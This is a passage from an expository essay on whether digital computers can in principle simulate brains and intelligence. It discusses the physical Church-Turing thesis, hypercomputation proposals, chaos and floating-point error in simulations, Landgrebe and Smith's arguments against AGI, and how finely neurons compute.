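An ordinary Turing machine does not satisfy the principle in classical physics, because a classical system has a continuum of possible states and a Turing machine has only as many possible finite inputs as there are whole numbers. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that it could perfectly simulate any real system with finitely many distinguishable states. Stephen Wolfram published a similar thesis in the same year. Copeland and the philosopher Oron Shagrir later stated a version for ordinary computers, in which a universal Turing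 machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy.

This approximate version is enough for the dispute about intelligence because the simulation only has to give the right sort of response, as with Turing's differential analyzer. Landgrebe and Smith reject Deutsch's principle because they think complex systems such as brains cannot be modeled mathematically, which is a separate objection from uncomputability.

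### Bold and modest theses

In another Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Piccinini distinguishes bold versions of the physical thesis, on which a Turing machine can compute every physical process, from a modest one, on which it can compute every function that a usable physical device can compute.

Bold versions are easy to refute if they require exact simulation. If radioactive decay is truly random, an endless record of it is almost certainly uncomputable, like an endless series of coin tosses. If space is continuous, a rolling ball almost always moves from one uncomputable position to another. But nobody can use the record or the ball to solve a problem that a computer can't.

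Piccinini's modest thesis therefore applies only to processes that meet six conditions. A user must be able to read the inputs and outputs without error, choose an input and set the device to work on it, and repeat the process to check the result. A fixed rule that can be stated without mentioning the device must link inputs to outputs. The device must be possible to build, and it must not break down before it finishes.

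These conditions help to sort the critics' claims. Penrose's mathematicians take readable questions and give readable answers, and whether an answer is true does not depend on the mathematician. If Penrose is right, they come close to being a counterexample to the modest thesis. A critic who says only that the voltages in neurons have uncomputable exact values contradicts a bold thesis, but has not yet named anything that people can do and computers can't. However, the modest thesis would not by itself guarantee that a computer can simulate a person, because much of what people do, such as joking with a friend, follows no fixed rule and is not repeatable. Copeland and Shagrir's approximate version would guarantee that a computer can do so.

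### What quantum computers add

The bits of a quantum computer, called qubits, can be in superpositions of 0 and 1. A complete description of n qubits takes 2^n numbers, which determine the probabilities of the possible measurements. A digital computer can store these numbers to as many digits as it needs, update them at each step of the quantum program, and then choose a result with the right probabilities. Deutsch showed that his quantum computer computes exactly the same functions of whole numbers as a Turing machine.

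A digital computer can simulate a quantum computer, but it needs far more memory or time as the number of qubits grows. Storing the general state of fifty qubits takes about 10^15 numbers, and a hundred qubits take about 10^30. Some methods use less memory, but the general ones still take exponentially long.

In one of Deutsch's early examples of how a quantum computer can save time, a program takes a day to turn an input of 0 or 1 into a forecast, also 0 or 1, and an investor needs to know only whether the two forecasts agree. An ordinary computer needs two days to run the program on both inputs. A quantum computer can run it once on a superposition of the inputs, with a one-half chance of revealing whether the forecasts agree. Otherwise it reveals nothing, and the investor does not invest that day. This saves no time on average, but on half of all days the investor gets the answer in time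 to use it. Peter Shor found a much bigger advantage in 1994 with a quantum method for factoring large numbers that is far faster than any published method for ordinary computers.

Ulmann and colleagues conclude that quantum computing may change what is efficiently computable but not what is computable. So even if brains used quantum computation, which Tegmark's estimates of decoherence make unlikely, digital machines could still compute the same things. The only remaining objection would be that the machines might need impractical amounts of time or memory, and engineers could respond by adding quantum parts.

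### How many states can a brain have?

Another argument for the physical thesis is that a brain can hold only a finite amount of information. It relies on a limit on entropy that the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 1981 to protect the second law of thermodynamics, according to which total entropy never decreases. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with a system's outward appearance. When a box falls into a black hole, the box's entropy disappears from view, while the black hole's entropy grows by an amount that depends on the energy it gains. If a small box with little energy could have unlimited entropy, total entropy could decrease. In *Limitations on quantum information from black hole physics*, Bekenstein derives the limit for bounded systems whose own gravity is weak, which include brains.

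*Dimensional Equations of Entropy* (2015) gives the limit as

S ≤ 2πkRE/ħc,

where S is the entropy, R is the radius of a sphere that encloses the system, E is its total energy including the energy of its mass, k is Boltzmann's constant, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. Since E = mc², dividing by k ln 2 gives the limit in bits as

2πcRm/(ħ ln 2).

A brain has a mass of about 1.5 kilograms and the volume of a sphere about 6.7 centimeters in radius. For these values, the limit is about 2.6 × 10^42 bits, so a brain can have at most about 2^(2.6 × 10^42) states that a measurement could perfectly distinguish.

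This is a very loose upper limit, because it counts every way of arranging the energy in the brain's mass. *Complexity, action, and black holes* (2015) notes that a modern hard drive holds about 10^28 times less information than its Bekenstein limit allows. The entropy of ordinary matter is a better guide. At body temperature, 1.5 kilograms of water has an entropy of roughly 6,000 joules per kelvin, or about 6 × 10^26 bits. That is enough to specify the arrangement of its molecules as finely as quantum physics allows. Very little of this detail is likely to matter for thought.

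If the argument is right, no brain can store a number with infinitely many usable digits, so brains can't work like Siegelmann and Sontag's networks with real weights. But we can know how many states a system has without knowing the rule that takes it from one to the next. As with the table of every conversation, a computable table of rules exists, but its existence doesn't help anyone find it or make the simulation feasible. Storing 2.6 × 10^42 bits would take more than 10^17 kilograms of silicon, even at one atom per bit. An exact quantum simulation would be far harder, since the number of quantities to track doubles with each added qubit.

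There is also some doubt about what Bekenstein's limit applies to. Horacio Casini proved a precise version in 2008, which concerns how well measurements within a region can distinguish the matter there from empty space. In *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, Hayden and Wang (2023) call the idea that Bekenstein's limit applies to information in general "folklore rather than established fact". They studied a sender who transmits messages by creating particles of different species, and an accelerating receiver who can observe only part of space and whose acceleration adds noise. Ordinary bits and qubits obeyed the limit, but zero-bits, a weaker quantum resource for tasks such as checking whether a received state matches a particular one, obeyed it only when the sender also had limited space and energy. This exception gives critics of digital computers little support, because everything that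 sends or receives signals within a brain has limited space and energy.

### Endless computation in a finite time

Some proposals for hypercomputation need no infinitely precise quantities. One is a Turing machine that takes one second for its first step, half a second for its second, a quarter of a second for its third, and so on, completing infinitely many steps within two seconds. It could solve the halting problem by Putnam's method of answering "runs forever" and changing the answer if the program stops, because the answer would be final after two seconds.

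In 2001 the mathematician E. B. Davies described how a machine in a Newtonian world might do something similar by building a smaller and faster copy of itself, which then does the same. In the real world, the size of atoms limits how small the copies can get. If each copy were half as wide as the one before, a machine one meter wide would reach roughly the width of an atom after 33 copies.

General relativity suggests a different method, because clocks in different places can run at different rates. Itamar Pitowsky and Mark Hogarth studied spacetimes in which a computer can run forever by its own clock, while an observer on a different path needs only a finite time to reach a point where a signal sent at any moment of the computer's run would already have arrived. The computer runs a program and sends a signal if the program stops. If the observer reaches that point without receiving a signal,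 the program never stops. Gábor Etesi and István Németi suggested in 2002 that a huge rotating black hole might make this possible, with the observer falling in while the computer stays outside.

Nobody knows whether our universe contains a region with the right structure. Even if it does, a computer that needs unlimited matter and runs forever is certain to malfunction eventually, as the philosopher Tim Button has pointed out. With a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking down each year, it would have about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10 billion years, and no chance of lasting forever. The nearest suitable black hole is also probably out of our reach.

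Building one of these machines would refute the modest physical thesis, but it would not show that brains are more powerful than digital computers. Near the Earth's surface, a clock at the top of a brain runs faster than one at the bottom by only about one part in 10^17, so brains could not use the effect these machines rely on.

### Reading an uncomputable constant

Nature might instead contain a constant whose digits encode the answers to uncomputable questions. Deutsch mentions the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who showed how efficiently a single number could store such answers. Chaitin's best-known constant is the probability that a program whose bits are chosen by coin tosses eventually stops, in a format where no program is the beginning of another.

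If we know the first n binary digits of this constant, we can run all programs side by side and keep a total, adding 1/2^k whenever a program of k bits stops. Eventually the total reaches the number those n digits give. After that, no other program of n bits or fewer can stop, because it would add at least 1/2^n and push the total above the constant. With a hundred digits, we could therefore solve the halting problem for every program of up to a hundred bits, although it would take far too long to be practical.

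The logician Martin Davis dismissed hypercomputation as a myth, objecting that it amounts to little more than the observation that "if non-computable inputs are permitted, then non-computable outputs are attainable." This describes neural networks with uncomputable weights well, along with any machine whose builders must supply an uncomputable constant. Nature might already have supplied such a constant, but it would probably be as useless as a random weight in a neural network, and there is no reason to expect useful digits in, say, the mass of an electron. Davis's objection does not apply to the relativistic computer, which starts from an ordinary program and gets its extra power from endless time.

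Edwin Beggs, José Félix Costa and John Tucker studied how long it would take to read such a constant. They treated a physical experiment as something a Turing machine can query during a calculation. In one of their examples, the constant is the mass of a stationary particle, and the machine fires particles of known mass at it. After an elastic collision, the fired particle continues forward if it is heavier than the stationary one and bounces back if it is lighter. Each collision lets the machine halve the range of possible masses, which gives it one more binary digit of the constant.

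But the closer the two masses are, the more slowly the fired particle moves after the collision, and the longer it takes to reach a detector. Its speed is roughly proportional to the difference between the masses, so each new digit can take about twice as long as the last. If the first digit took a millisecond, the fiftieth would take about 18,000 years. In T steps, a machine can therefore use a number of digits that grows only with the logarithm of T, whereas Siegelmann and Sontag's idealized network can use a number proportional to T.

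The time needed to measure each digit depends on the experiment. If particles bounce off a perfectly sharp wedge whose position is the unknown constant, each digit takes about the same time, but rounding the edge brings back the exponential delay. Beggs, Costa and Tucker conjecture that all realistic measurements of this type have this delay. It would make this kind of hypercomputation extremely slow but does not rule it out, because a machine with unlimited time and no noise could still read every digit.

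Tien Kieu proposed a quantum machine to decide whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers, which no program can do for every equation. He encoded the equation in the energy of a quantum system, so that the state of lowest energy would reveal a solution if there was one. But the system would need infinite precision, and nobody has found a reliable way to tell when it has reached that state. No Turing machine can work out when to read the answer, either.

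### How could anyone test a hypercomputer?

Suppose an inventor claims to have a box that solves the halting problem. When the box outputs "stops" for a program, an ordinary computer can confirm the answer by running the program until it stops. When the box outputs "runs forever", running the program can prove the answer wrong, if the program stops, but can never prove it right. And after any finite number of tests, some ordinary program would have given all the same answers as the box.

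Deutsch calls it a fallacy to conclude that we could never know we had a hypercomputer. Checking a calculator against another calculator only compares two machines, and he thinks we trust calculators because we believe the physical theory behind their design. Similarly, a theory that had passed many other tests could justify trusting a hypercomputer, as long as removing the theory's prediction about that machine would spoil the rest of the theory.

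Deutsch is right that theory can support claims that direct tests can't establish. The standard of evidence would still be very high, especially for an uncomputable constant. A rival theory could replace the constant with a fraction that agrees with it to every digit anyone has measured, and both theories would fit all the evidence so far. Physicists would have good reason to prefer the theory with the uncomputable constant only if it were simpler or explained more.

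### The standing of the physical thesis

In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no program can decide in every case whether a quantum material has a spectral gap, a minimum amount of energy needed to raise it from its lowest state. They encoded a program in the interactions between neighboring particles so that the gap depends on whether the program stops. The descriptions of these interactions are computable, so Davis's objection doesn't apply.

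However, the question is about an idealized material of unlimited size, and a computer can in principle work out the energies of any finite piece. Cubitt has also acknowledged that the materials in the proof are somewhat artificial. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, notes that experiments cannot measure undecidable properties of this kind. According to Wolpert, nobody has ever proposed an experiment on a closed system with fully specified starting conditions whose result a powerful enough computer could not in theory calculate in advance. For random events such as radioactive decay, this has to mean calculating the probabilities.

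The physical Church-Turing thesis is therefore an empirical conjecture without an accepted counterexample. Copeland and Shagrir consider their approximate version an open question, and Piccinini finds the modest version plausible because every computing device built so far computes only what a Turing machine can. Penrose expects an exception in the collapse of quantum superpositions, but no experiment has found one. Brains are warm, and their chemistry works at energies physicists have studied thoroughly, so they are an unlikely place to find the first uncomputable process.

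## Chaotic and complex systems: where digital models fail

Even if every process in the brain is computable, a digital model of a brain could go wrong. Computer programs usually store each number with a fixed number of digits, and in some systems the discarded digits soon affect the result more than the stored ones. Peter Coveney, a computational scientist at University College London, and his colleagues have measured how badly this distorts simulations of simple systems. Landgrebe and Smith argue instead that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a brain for a computer to run.

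### Doubling a number until nothing is left

A system is chaotic if it stays within bounds while tiny differences in its state grow exponentially. Edward Lorenz encountered this behavior at MIT in 1961, when he repeated part of a weather simulation using rounded numbers from a printout. The results soon bore no resemblance to the first run.

The doubling map is one of the simplest chaotic systems. It takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, and subtracts 1 if the result is 1 or more, which mathematicians write as

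x → 2x mod 1.

The doubling map doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part of the result. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, then returns to 0.6 and repeats those four numbers forever. Any small difference between two starting numbers also doubles with each step, so numbers that start a millionth apart bear no relation to each other after about 20 steps.

A computer gets this wrong. In binary, doubling moves the point one place to the right, as multiplying by ten does in decimal, and subtracting 1 removes a 1 that has moved in front of the point. Each step therefore deletes the first digit after the point and keeps the rest. Starting with 0.1011, which is 11/16, the map gives

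0.1011 → 0.011 → 0.11 → 0.1 → 0,

or 11/16, 3/8, 3/4, 1/2 and 0. A number with L binary digits after the point reaches 0 in at most L steps and stays there. The true map doesn't do this to most numbers, because most have infinitely many binary digits. One third, for example, is 0.010101..., and it alternates forever with two thirds, which is 0.101010.... An irrational number never repeats, and almost all of them spend equal time in intervals of equal length, so their long-run average is 1/2.

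No finite string of binary digits equals 0.3 exactly, so a computer stores a nearby number instead. In the standard double-precision format, that number has 54 binary digits after the point, and the computer roughly follows the loop about 13 times before reaching 0. *When Chaos Meets Computers* (Li, 2004) calculates that a random starting number takes about 53 steps on average to reach 0. The longest runs take 1,074 steps and start from tiny numbers whose binary digits begin with a long row of zeros. The computer doubles and subtracts without rounding, so the only error is in the starting number.

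### Averages over every possible start

Researchers who simulate turbulence or colliding molecules gave up on computing exact paths long ago. They rely on averages, hoping the errors cancel out. Boghosian, Coveney and Wang (2019), in *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, tested whether they do on a more general map, which multiplies a number by a fixed β and keeps only the fractional part of the result. Mathematicians know its exact long-run averages.

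The single-precision format, which has 24 significant bits, contains only about a billion numbers between 0 and 1. A computer that starts from any of them must eventually return to a number it has already visited, and then it repeats the same loop. Boghosian and colleagues found all of these loops and calculated the share of starting numbers that leads to each. This gave them the averages a computer would produce if it could run forever from infinitely many starting points.

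When β is an even number, such as 2, every run ends at 0. Odd values of β gave nearly correct averages, though the errors were about 100 times larger than rounding would explain. Fractional values gave wrong answers that looked plausible. The average value of a power of x was off by up to 2.5 percent for β = 5/4, 7.5 percent for 3/2 and 14 percent for 4/3. The exact map for β = 3/2 has loops of every length from three steps up, but the computer's version had only ten, and the longest was 11,050 steps.

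Boghosian and colleagues concluded that more digits wouldn't solve the problem, because a computer would still have only finitely many numbers, all of them fractions whose denominators are powers of 2. In Tufts Now (2019), Boghosian added that neither base-3 arithmetic nor quantum computers would help if they stored numbers in a similar format. Coveney said that the behavior of chaotic systems is "richer than any digital computer can capture," a claim accompanied by a calculation.

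The calculation covered only single precision, however, and Klöwer, Coveney and colleagues (2023) later reached a different conclusion in *Periodic orbits in chaotic systems simulated at low precision*. They found that for multipliers between 1 and 2, more precise formats gave more accurate results, and double precision came close to the exact answer. Only even whole-number multipliers failed at every precision. They also tried an unusual format that stores logarithms, in which subtracting 1 causes a small rounding error. This error kept putting new digits at the end of the number, so the doubling map no longer collapsed. By their measure, this format came ten times closer to the correct distribution than the formats that doubled exactly.

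### Fewer bits and random rounding

Chip designers are moving toward number formats with fewer bits, mainly because of demand from AI. In *On the Statistical Reliability of Chaotic Simulations at Reduced Precision*, Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026) studied how lower precision affects four chaotic maps, using every precision from 1 to 24 significant bits. Three of the maps multiply by a constant (2, 4/3 or the golden ratio, about 1.618) and keep the fractional part. The fourth is the logistic map, x → 4x(1 − x). Ah-Weng and Coveney tracked the probability of every number in each format for 10,000 steps, so their results contain no sampling error.

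As a computer applies a chaotic map over and over, it can reach fewer and fewer numbers. In the logistic map, for example, 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84. A format has finitely many numbers, and each leads to exactly one number, so if two lead to the same number, some other number has none leading to it. A run can start at that number but never return to it. Numbers that can be reached only from it drop out next, and this continues until only the numbers in repeating loops remain. At 24 bits, more than 99.9 percent of the logistic map's numbers dropped out within 100 steps.

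The table shows how this affected the logistic map. The error is the average distance the simulated values would have to move, on a scale from 0 to 1, to match the correct distribution.

| Significant bits | Numbers still in use after 100 steps | Steps before a correct distribution is off by 0.01 | Smallest error from evenly spread starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | under 1,000,000 | 381 | 0.0005, after 95 steps |
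| 11 | 125 | 12 | 0.005, after 14 steps |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.03, after 4 steps |

Running a simulation for longer can therefore make its answer less accurate. At 24 bits, the average over 95 steps was about 200 times more accurate than the average over an endless run. Adding a bit can also increase the error, which for an endless run was about six times larger at 24 bits than at 23.

Ordinary rounding picks the nearest available number. Stochastic rounding picks at random between the two neighbors, with the closer one more likely, so a value three tenths of the way up rounds up 30 percent of the time. This can push a run out of a false loop. Compared with ordinary rounding, it made the final error for the golden-ratio map about 165 times smaller at 24 bits but 2.4 times larger at 11 bits. The error can grow because a random step can land a run on exactly 0, where no more rounding occurs and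 the run stays there. The doubling map still collapsed because it involves no rounding.

Larger systems seem to be affected much less. Ah-Weng and Coveney note that weather and climate models have given good results at low precision, perhaps because they have so many more possible states. Klöwer and colleagues tested this with a ring of linked variables that Lorenz devised in 1996 as a toy model of the atmosphere. With 16-bit numbers, the longest loop they found had 6,756 steps for four variables, 294,995 for five and about 33 billion for nine. At that rate, a model with a million variables would run for about 10^100,000 steps before repeating. They caution that loop length may grow more slowly in other systems, and that they don't know how far even high-precision simulations of large systems depart from the true solution. But a model of a brain would have a huge number of variables, so the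 one-variable maps are a poor guide to it.

### From simple chaos to minds

Roger Highfield of the Science Museum in London has often written with Coveney about these limits. In *From digital hype to analogue reality*, Coveney and Highfield (2020) argued that digital computers are more restricted than many people realize, and that simulation will come to rely more on analog machines. Highfield (2026) extended the argument to minds in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*. He argued that brains are full of feedback and chaos, that a digital simulation of chaos can end up quite unlike the original, and that adding more digits doesn't fix this. If consciousness depends on faithfully reproducing the dynamics of a living brain, he sees little reason to assume that a digital machine could be conscious.

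This argument is about consciousness, and it applies to intelligence only if intelligence also depends on faithfully reproducing those dynamics. Its claim about extra digits is too strong, because the 2023 results support it for even multipliers but not for multipliers between 1 and 2.

A bigger problem is that the experiments compare a computer with an ideal map, whose numbers have infinitely many digits. No physical system follows that map either. Suppose a circuit holds a voltage between 0 and 1, repeatedly doubles it, and subtracts 1 volt when necessary to keep it in that range. If noise shifts the voltage by a ten-thousandth of a volt, the shift grows to 0.8 volts after 13 steps, and the voltage then depends on the noise rather than on its starting value. With the typical precision of analog computers, one part in 1,000 to one part in 10,000, the circuit follows the ideal map for 10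 to 14 steps. A double-precision computer follows it for about 50. The circuit also follows a slightly different map, because no amplifier multiplies by exactly 2.

The circuit's one advantage is that its voltage keeps wandering after the computer's number has stopped at 0. Noise adds new digits at one end of the number the voltage represents as doubling removes them from the other, but a digital computer can get new digits too.

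### Replacing the lost digits

A computer can follow the path from a particular number for longer if it starts with more of that number's digits. Each step of the doubling map uses up one binary digit, so finding where π/4 lands after 1,000 steps, to within a thousandth, takes about 1,010 binary digits, or the storage space of about 126 letters of text. *On the numerical simulation of propagation of micro-level inherent uncertainty* (2011) uses the same starting number to show that the results are reliable for any finite number of steps if the start is accurate enough.

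The same approach works for harder problems. The motion of three bodies that attract one another by gravity is a famous example of chaos. *On the periodic solutions of the three-body problem* describes clean numerical simulation, which increases the number of digits and the accuracy of each step, then checks the result against an even more accurate run. Using this method on a supercomputer, Li and Liao found 695 families of repeating orbits for three equal masses.

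A computer with limited memory can't follow the doubling map forever, however many digits it starts with. Extra digits also help only if someone knows the starting state that precisely, and nobody does for a physical system. The 2011 paper suggests that a physical system may not even have those digits, and that chaos could amplify this inherent uncertainty at the smallest scales until it becomes visible randomness.

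Another remedy is to toss a coin at each step and write the result in the last place, which doubling has just emptied. If the computer keeps 20 binary digits, they are always the first 20 digits of a true path, which starts from the number made up of the computer's original digits followed by the coin tosses. This path is typical, because the digits of a randomly chosen real number behave like coin tosses. The run never gets stuck at 0, and its long-run averages are right to about one part in a million. But it follows a number that differs from the intended one by less than a millionth, and after 20 steps the two paths are unrelated. The method works this well only because doubling shifts the digits. For other maps, randomness can make things worse, as stochastic rounding did at 11 bits.

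Mathematicians have also proved that some computed paths stay close to a true path that starts from a slightly different number. Such a true path "shadows" the computed one. Silva, Milani and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Hammel et al. (1987)*, recount a theorem by Hammel, Yorke and Grebogi that, for one version of the logistic map, a true path stays within a hundred-millionth of the computed path for ten million steps. The computer then shows something the system could really do, though not what it would do from the exact starting number.

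Shadowing doesn't guarantee correct averages, because the true path that shadows a computed one may be very unusual. Boghosian and colleagues point out that a computed doubling sequence that ends at 0 is a true path, but almost no true paths end there. Corless (2025), in *Numerical Methods for Chaotic ODE*, gives a similar example, the Gauss map, which replaces x with the part of 1/x after the decimal point. Every computed path has a true path that shadows it forever, yet all the computed paths repeat themselves and almost none of the true ones do. Corless adds that the computed averages are still fairly good in practice, and that nobody has fully explained why. *Computed chaos or numerical errors* cites a review by Do and Lai, who concluded that long-term shadowing is impossible in non-hyperbolic systems, where the directions in which errors grow and shrink are not cleanly separated.

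### Does thought depend on an exact path?

Corless solved the Lorenz equations twice, with slightly different accuracy settings. At time 50, the first variable was about 2.04 in one run and −3.41 in the other, but plots of the two runs looked the same. Each run exactly solved a slightly disturbed version of the equations. Corless argues that every useful model of a real system must have some features that survive such disturbances, because it can't be "sensitive to trucks passing by the laboratory."

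Human intelligence doesn't seem to depend on the exact path a brain's activity takes. The noise of a truck may change what someone thinks of next, but it doesn't stop them from adding numbers or holding a conversation. If brains are chaotic, their own noise must constantly send them down different paths, yet people remain intelligent. A simulation would need to follow only one such path, just as Turing's digital machine needed only to give a differential analyzer's answers with the right probabilities. Some abilities can't depend on chaos at all. For example, a person couldn't remember a friend's name for thirty years if it were stored in a quantity whose errors doubled at every step.

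These grounds aren't enough to dismiss the experiments, which found errors in averages as well as in exact paths. A simulated brain could produce the wrong statistics, and Ah-Weng and Coveney stress that nobody generally knows in advance how large such errors will be. But the worst errors arose in systems with one variable and no noise, many of them over endless runs, whereas a brain has many variables, a lot of noise and a limited life. Trained neural networks also seem to tolerate low-precision numbers. Corless was horrified to learn that they use 8-bit and even 4-bit numbers, reportedly with good results.

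To extend Highfield's argument to intelligence, someone would have to find a mental ability that depends on details finer than the brain's noise. It is hard to see how a brain could use such details reliably, so everyday mental abilities seem unlikely to depend on them.

### Systems that nobody can model

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Landgrebe and Smith argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They answered critics in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). They distinguish systems that explicit equations can describe from complex systems, such as organisms. The parts of a complex system depend on one another and on context, energy keeps flowing through it, and it has no stable set of possible states. They think human intelligence comes from a complex system and that mathematics can model such systems only partially, for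 reasons unrelated to rounding. Since a computer can only run mathematical models, they conclude that it can never be generally intelligent.

The most formal part of their case concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over a long time for one case equals the average over many cases at one time. They take a non-ergodic example from Ole Peters's work on economics, a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, at even odds.

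The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5 percent a round. But over time a single player wins about half the rounds, and a win and a loss together multiply the player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5 percent a round. If everyone starts with $100, after 100 rounds the typical player has about 52 cents, while a few enormous winners raise the average to about $13,000.

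Machine learning usually assumes that future cases will come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this assumption fails for non-ergodic processes, so success on past data doesn't guarantee success on future data. They hold that people and their surroundings are both non-ergodic, and that no training sample can therefore be adequate.

Yet the gamble is easy to model. A few lines of code can simulate it, and a program trained on enough rounds could learn the two factors and apply them to a fortune larger than any in its data. Although a player's wealth isn't ergodic, the factor is, because its average over many rounds for one player equals its average over many players in one round. Scientists often model a changing process by finding something about it that stays the same.

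Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is a simple case, but reply that it doesn't generalize to real complex systems, which lack such regularities. Some systems may lack them, but being non-ergodic doesn't imply this. Ergodicity doesn't make a system easy to simulate, either. The doubling map is ergodic, but when it is iterated in ordinary computer arithmetic, the values end up at 0.

### What Landgrebe and Smith do not claim

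Landgrebe and Smith are materialists who "do not claim that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known." They object to Deutsch's principle that a universal computing machine can simulate any finite physical system, partly because a simulation needs equations and a starting state. Simulating a brain would require describing roughly 10^26 interacting particles and the surroundings that constantly exchange energy and information with them.

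They make a similar point about a theorem that defenders of neural networks often cite. The theorem shows that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired, but not that training will find the right network. They are right, and the table of every conversation has the same weakness.

The number of particles, however, matters only to someone who wants to copy a particular brain exactly. The molecules in a brain change all the time, and the person stays intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith point out that intoxicating drugs impair intelligence though they disturb only part of the brain's functioning, and they infer that intelligence requires the whole system. But this shows only that some changes matter. The two also object that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce a single path of a non-ergodic system and could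 not predict an open environment, but the person whose brain it copied couldn't predict that environment either.

Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, distinguishes what nobody currently knows how to do from what is logically impossible, such as writing a program that solves the halting problem. Landgrebe and Smith claim in their book that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible in this second sense, but Rapaport finds no proof in it. They review existing methods and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg against the prospect of a revolution in mathematics. Rapaport replies that physicists before Newton could have ruled out calculus in the same way.

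Producing intelligence doesn't require writing down a model of a brain. Evolution produced brains without one, and training produces programs whose workings nobody fully understands. Landgrebe and Smith dispute the benchmarks on which such programs do well, and predict that machines will fail on sequences that weren't in their training material. Claude's 3SUM algorithm, which contradicted a hypothesis that experts had long accepted, counts against a strong version of that prediction.

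### Coping without a model

Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, reconstructs Landgrebe and Smith's case as two arguments. Both use the idea of an "adequate and synoptic" model, one whose predictions are accurate enough to rely on in the context where someone needs it. The coping argument runs as follows:

1. Some complex systems have no adequate and synoptic computational model.
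2. People cope with the world.
3. If brains were computers, people could cope only by having such models of some of the complex systems around them.
4. So brains are not computers.

Simon, a philosopher at the University of Montreal, grants the first step for the sake of argument and asks what "cope" means. If it means doing as well as someone who had these models, people don't cope, because storms, stock markets and other people regularly surprise them. If it means something less demanding, a brain that was a computer could cope using rough and partial models, so the third step is false.

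Rapaport makes the same point with self-driving cars. Landgrebe and Smith want them to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't that reliable, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than people do would be good enough. Landgrebe and Smith also warn that a machine with an inadequate model might answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question or miss a pun, but people make both mistakes too. Rapaport adds that a partial model can even be better than a complete one. A balloonist who knew the position of every atom of gas in the balloon would find most of that information worse than useless.

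Landgrebe and Smith think people cope by coupling with their surroundings, adjusting to them continuously without modeling them. Simon connects this view to a standard example from the philosophy of mind, James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. As the engine speeds up, two weighted arms on a turning spindle swing outward and partly close the steam valve, without any prediction or model of the engine. But digital machines can also cope by feedback. A digital controller can measure the engine's speed a hundred times a second and adjust the valve, also without a model of the engine.

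According to the emulation argument, brains are complex systems without adequate models, so no computer could emulate one closely enough, and brains are therefore not computers. Simon replies that this confuses copying an individual with producing something of the same kind, and calls his reply the argument from synthetic music. A synthesizer might play a piece without being able to reproduce one violinist's performance in every detail. Engineers might likewise build a system that works in the same general way as a brain without being able to emulate one person's brain. A particular brain could also be a computer even if it is too intricate to copy.

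Simon also notes that Landgrebe and Smith reject both analog and digital computation as accounts of intelligence. To make an analog computer behave like a brain, an engineer would need a model of the brain, just as with a digital computer. If Landgrebe and Smith's argument succeeded, it would rule out both kinds of machine, so it can't support the view that digital logic in particular is too limited for thought.

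## Measurements of the brain: how finely neurons compute

Continuous quantities could give brains an advantage over digital machines only if neurons set and read those quantities very finely. Some neuroscientists have measured how finely neurons do this by comparing neural connections that ought to be identical, and others by repeatedly giving one neuron the same input to see how much its output varies.

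### Spikes and graded signals

A neuron receives signals through synapses, the junctions where other neurons contact it. Most synapses are on its dendrites, the branches that collect its input. Each signal slightly raises or lowers the voltage across the cell's membrane. If the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a pulse of about a millisecond that travels down its output fiber, the axon. At the far end of the axon, the spike may release a packet of chemical transmitter, which changes the voltage of the next neuron.

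Spikes are the most digital of these signals. *Dynamic Control of Neurotransmitter Release by Presynaptic Potential* explains that the axon regenerates a spike all along its length, so the spike doesn't fade, and that an input below the threshold produces no spike. But *Past and Future of Analog-Digital Modulation of Synaptic Transmission* (Zbili and Debanne, 2019) reviews evidence that small changes in a neuron's voltage alter the height and width of its next spike, and that the spike's shape affects how strongly it acts on the next cell.

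A neuron's voltage looks smooth, but it depends on discrete parts. Electric current enters and leaves the cell through ion channels, which are proteins that each have a few shapes, some open and some closed. According to *Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels to neuronal noise*, heat makes the channels switch between these shapes at random, and each switch takes less than a millionth of a second.

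So the brain looks digital or analog depending on which part someone examines. Piccinini and Bahar (2013), in *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition*, argue that neural computation is its own kind, neither digital nor analog. They note that neurons usually signal to each other with trains of spikes, which are graded like a continuous signal but made of separate units like a string of digits. Suppose a neuron signals by how many spikes it fires in a tenth of a second. Moving one spike by a few milliseconds usually leaves the count unchanged, unlike swapping the digits of 12, which gives 21. The count also differs from a continuous signal such as a voltage, because it can be 7 or 8 but never 7.5.

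Piccinini and Bahar conclude that neuroscience needs its own mathematical theory of computation instead of one borrowed from digital or analog machines. They may well be right, but their conclusion is about how to explain the brain, not whether a digital computer could simulate it. A computer can store a train of spikes as a list of times, and those times only have to be as precise as the neurons' own timing.

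### How many strengths can a synapse have?

Learning changes the strength of synapses, so synaptic strength is a natural place to look for finely graded information. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues found a way to measure how precisely the brain sets this strength in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (2015). Many synapses sit on a spine, a tiny knob on a dendrite, and stronger synapses have spines with bigger heads. Occasionally one axon forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses have received the same spikes and are on the same cell, so if experience determines their strength, their spine heads should end up the same size. Any difference in size shows how imprecisely the brain sets synaptic strength.

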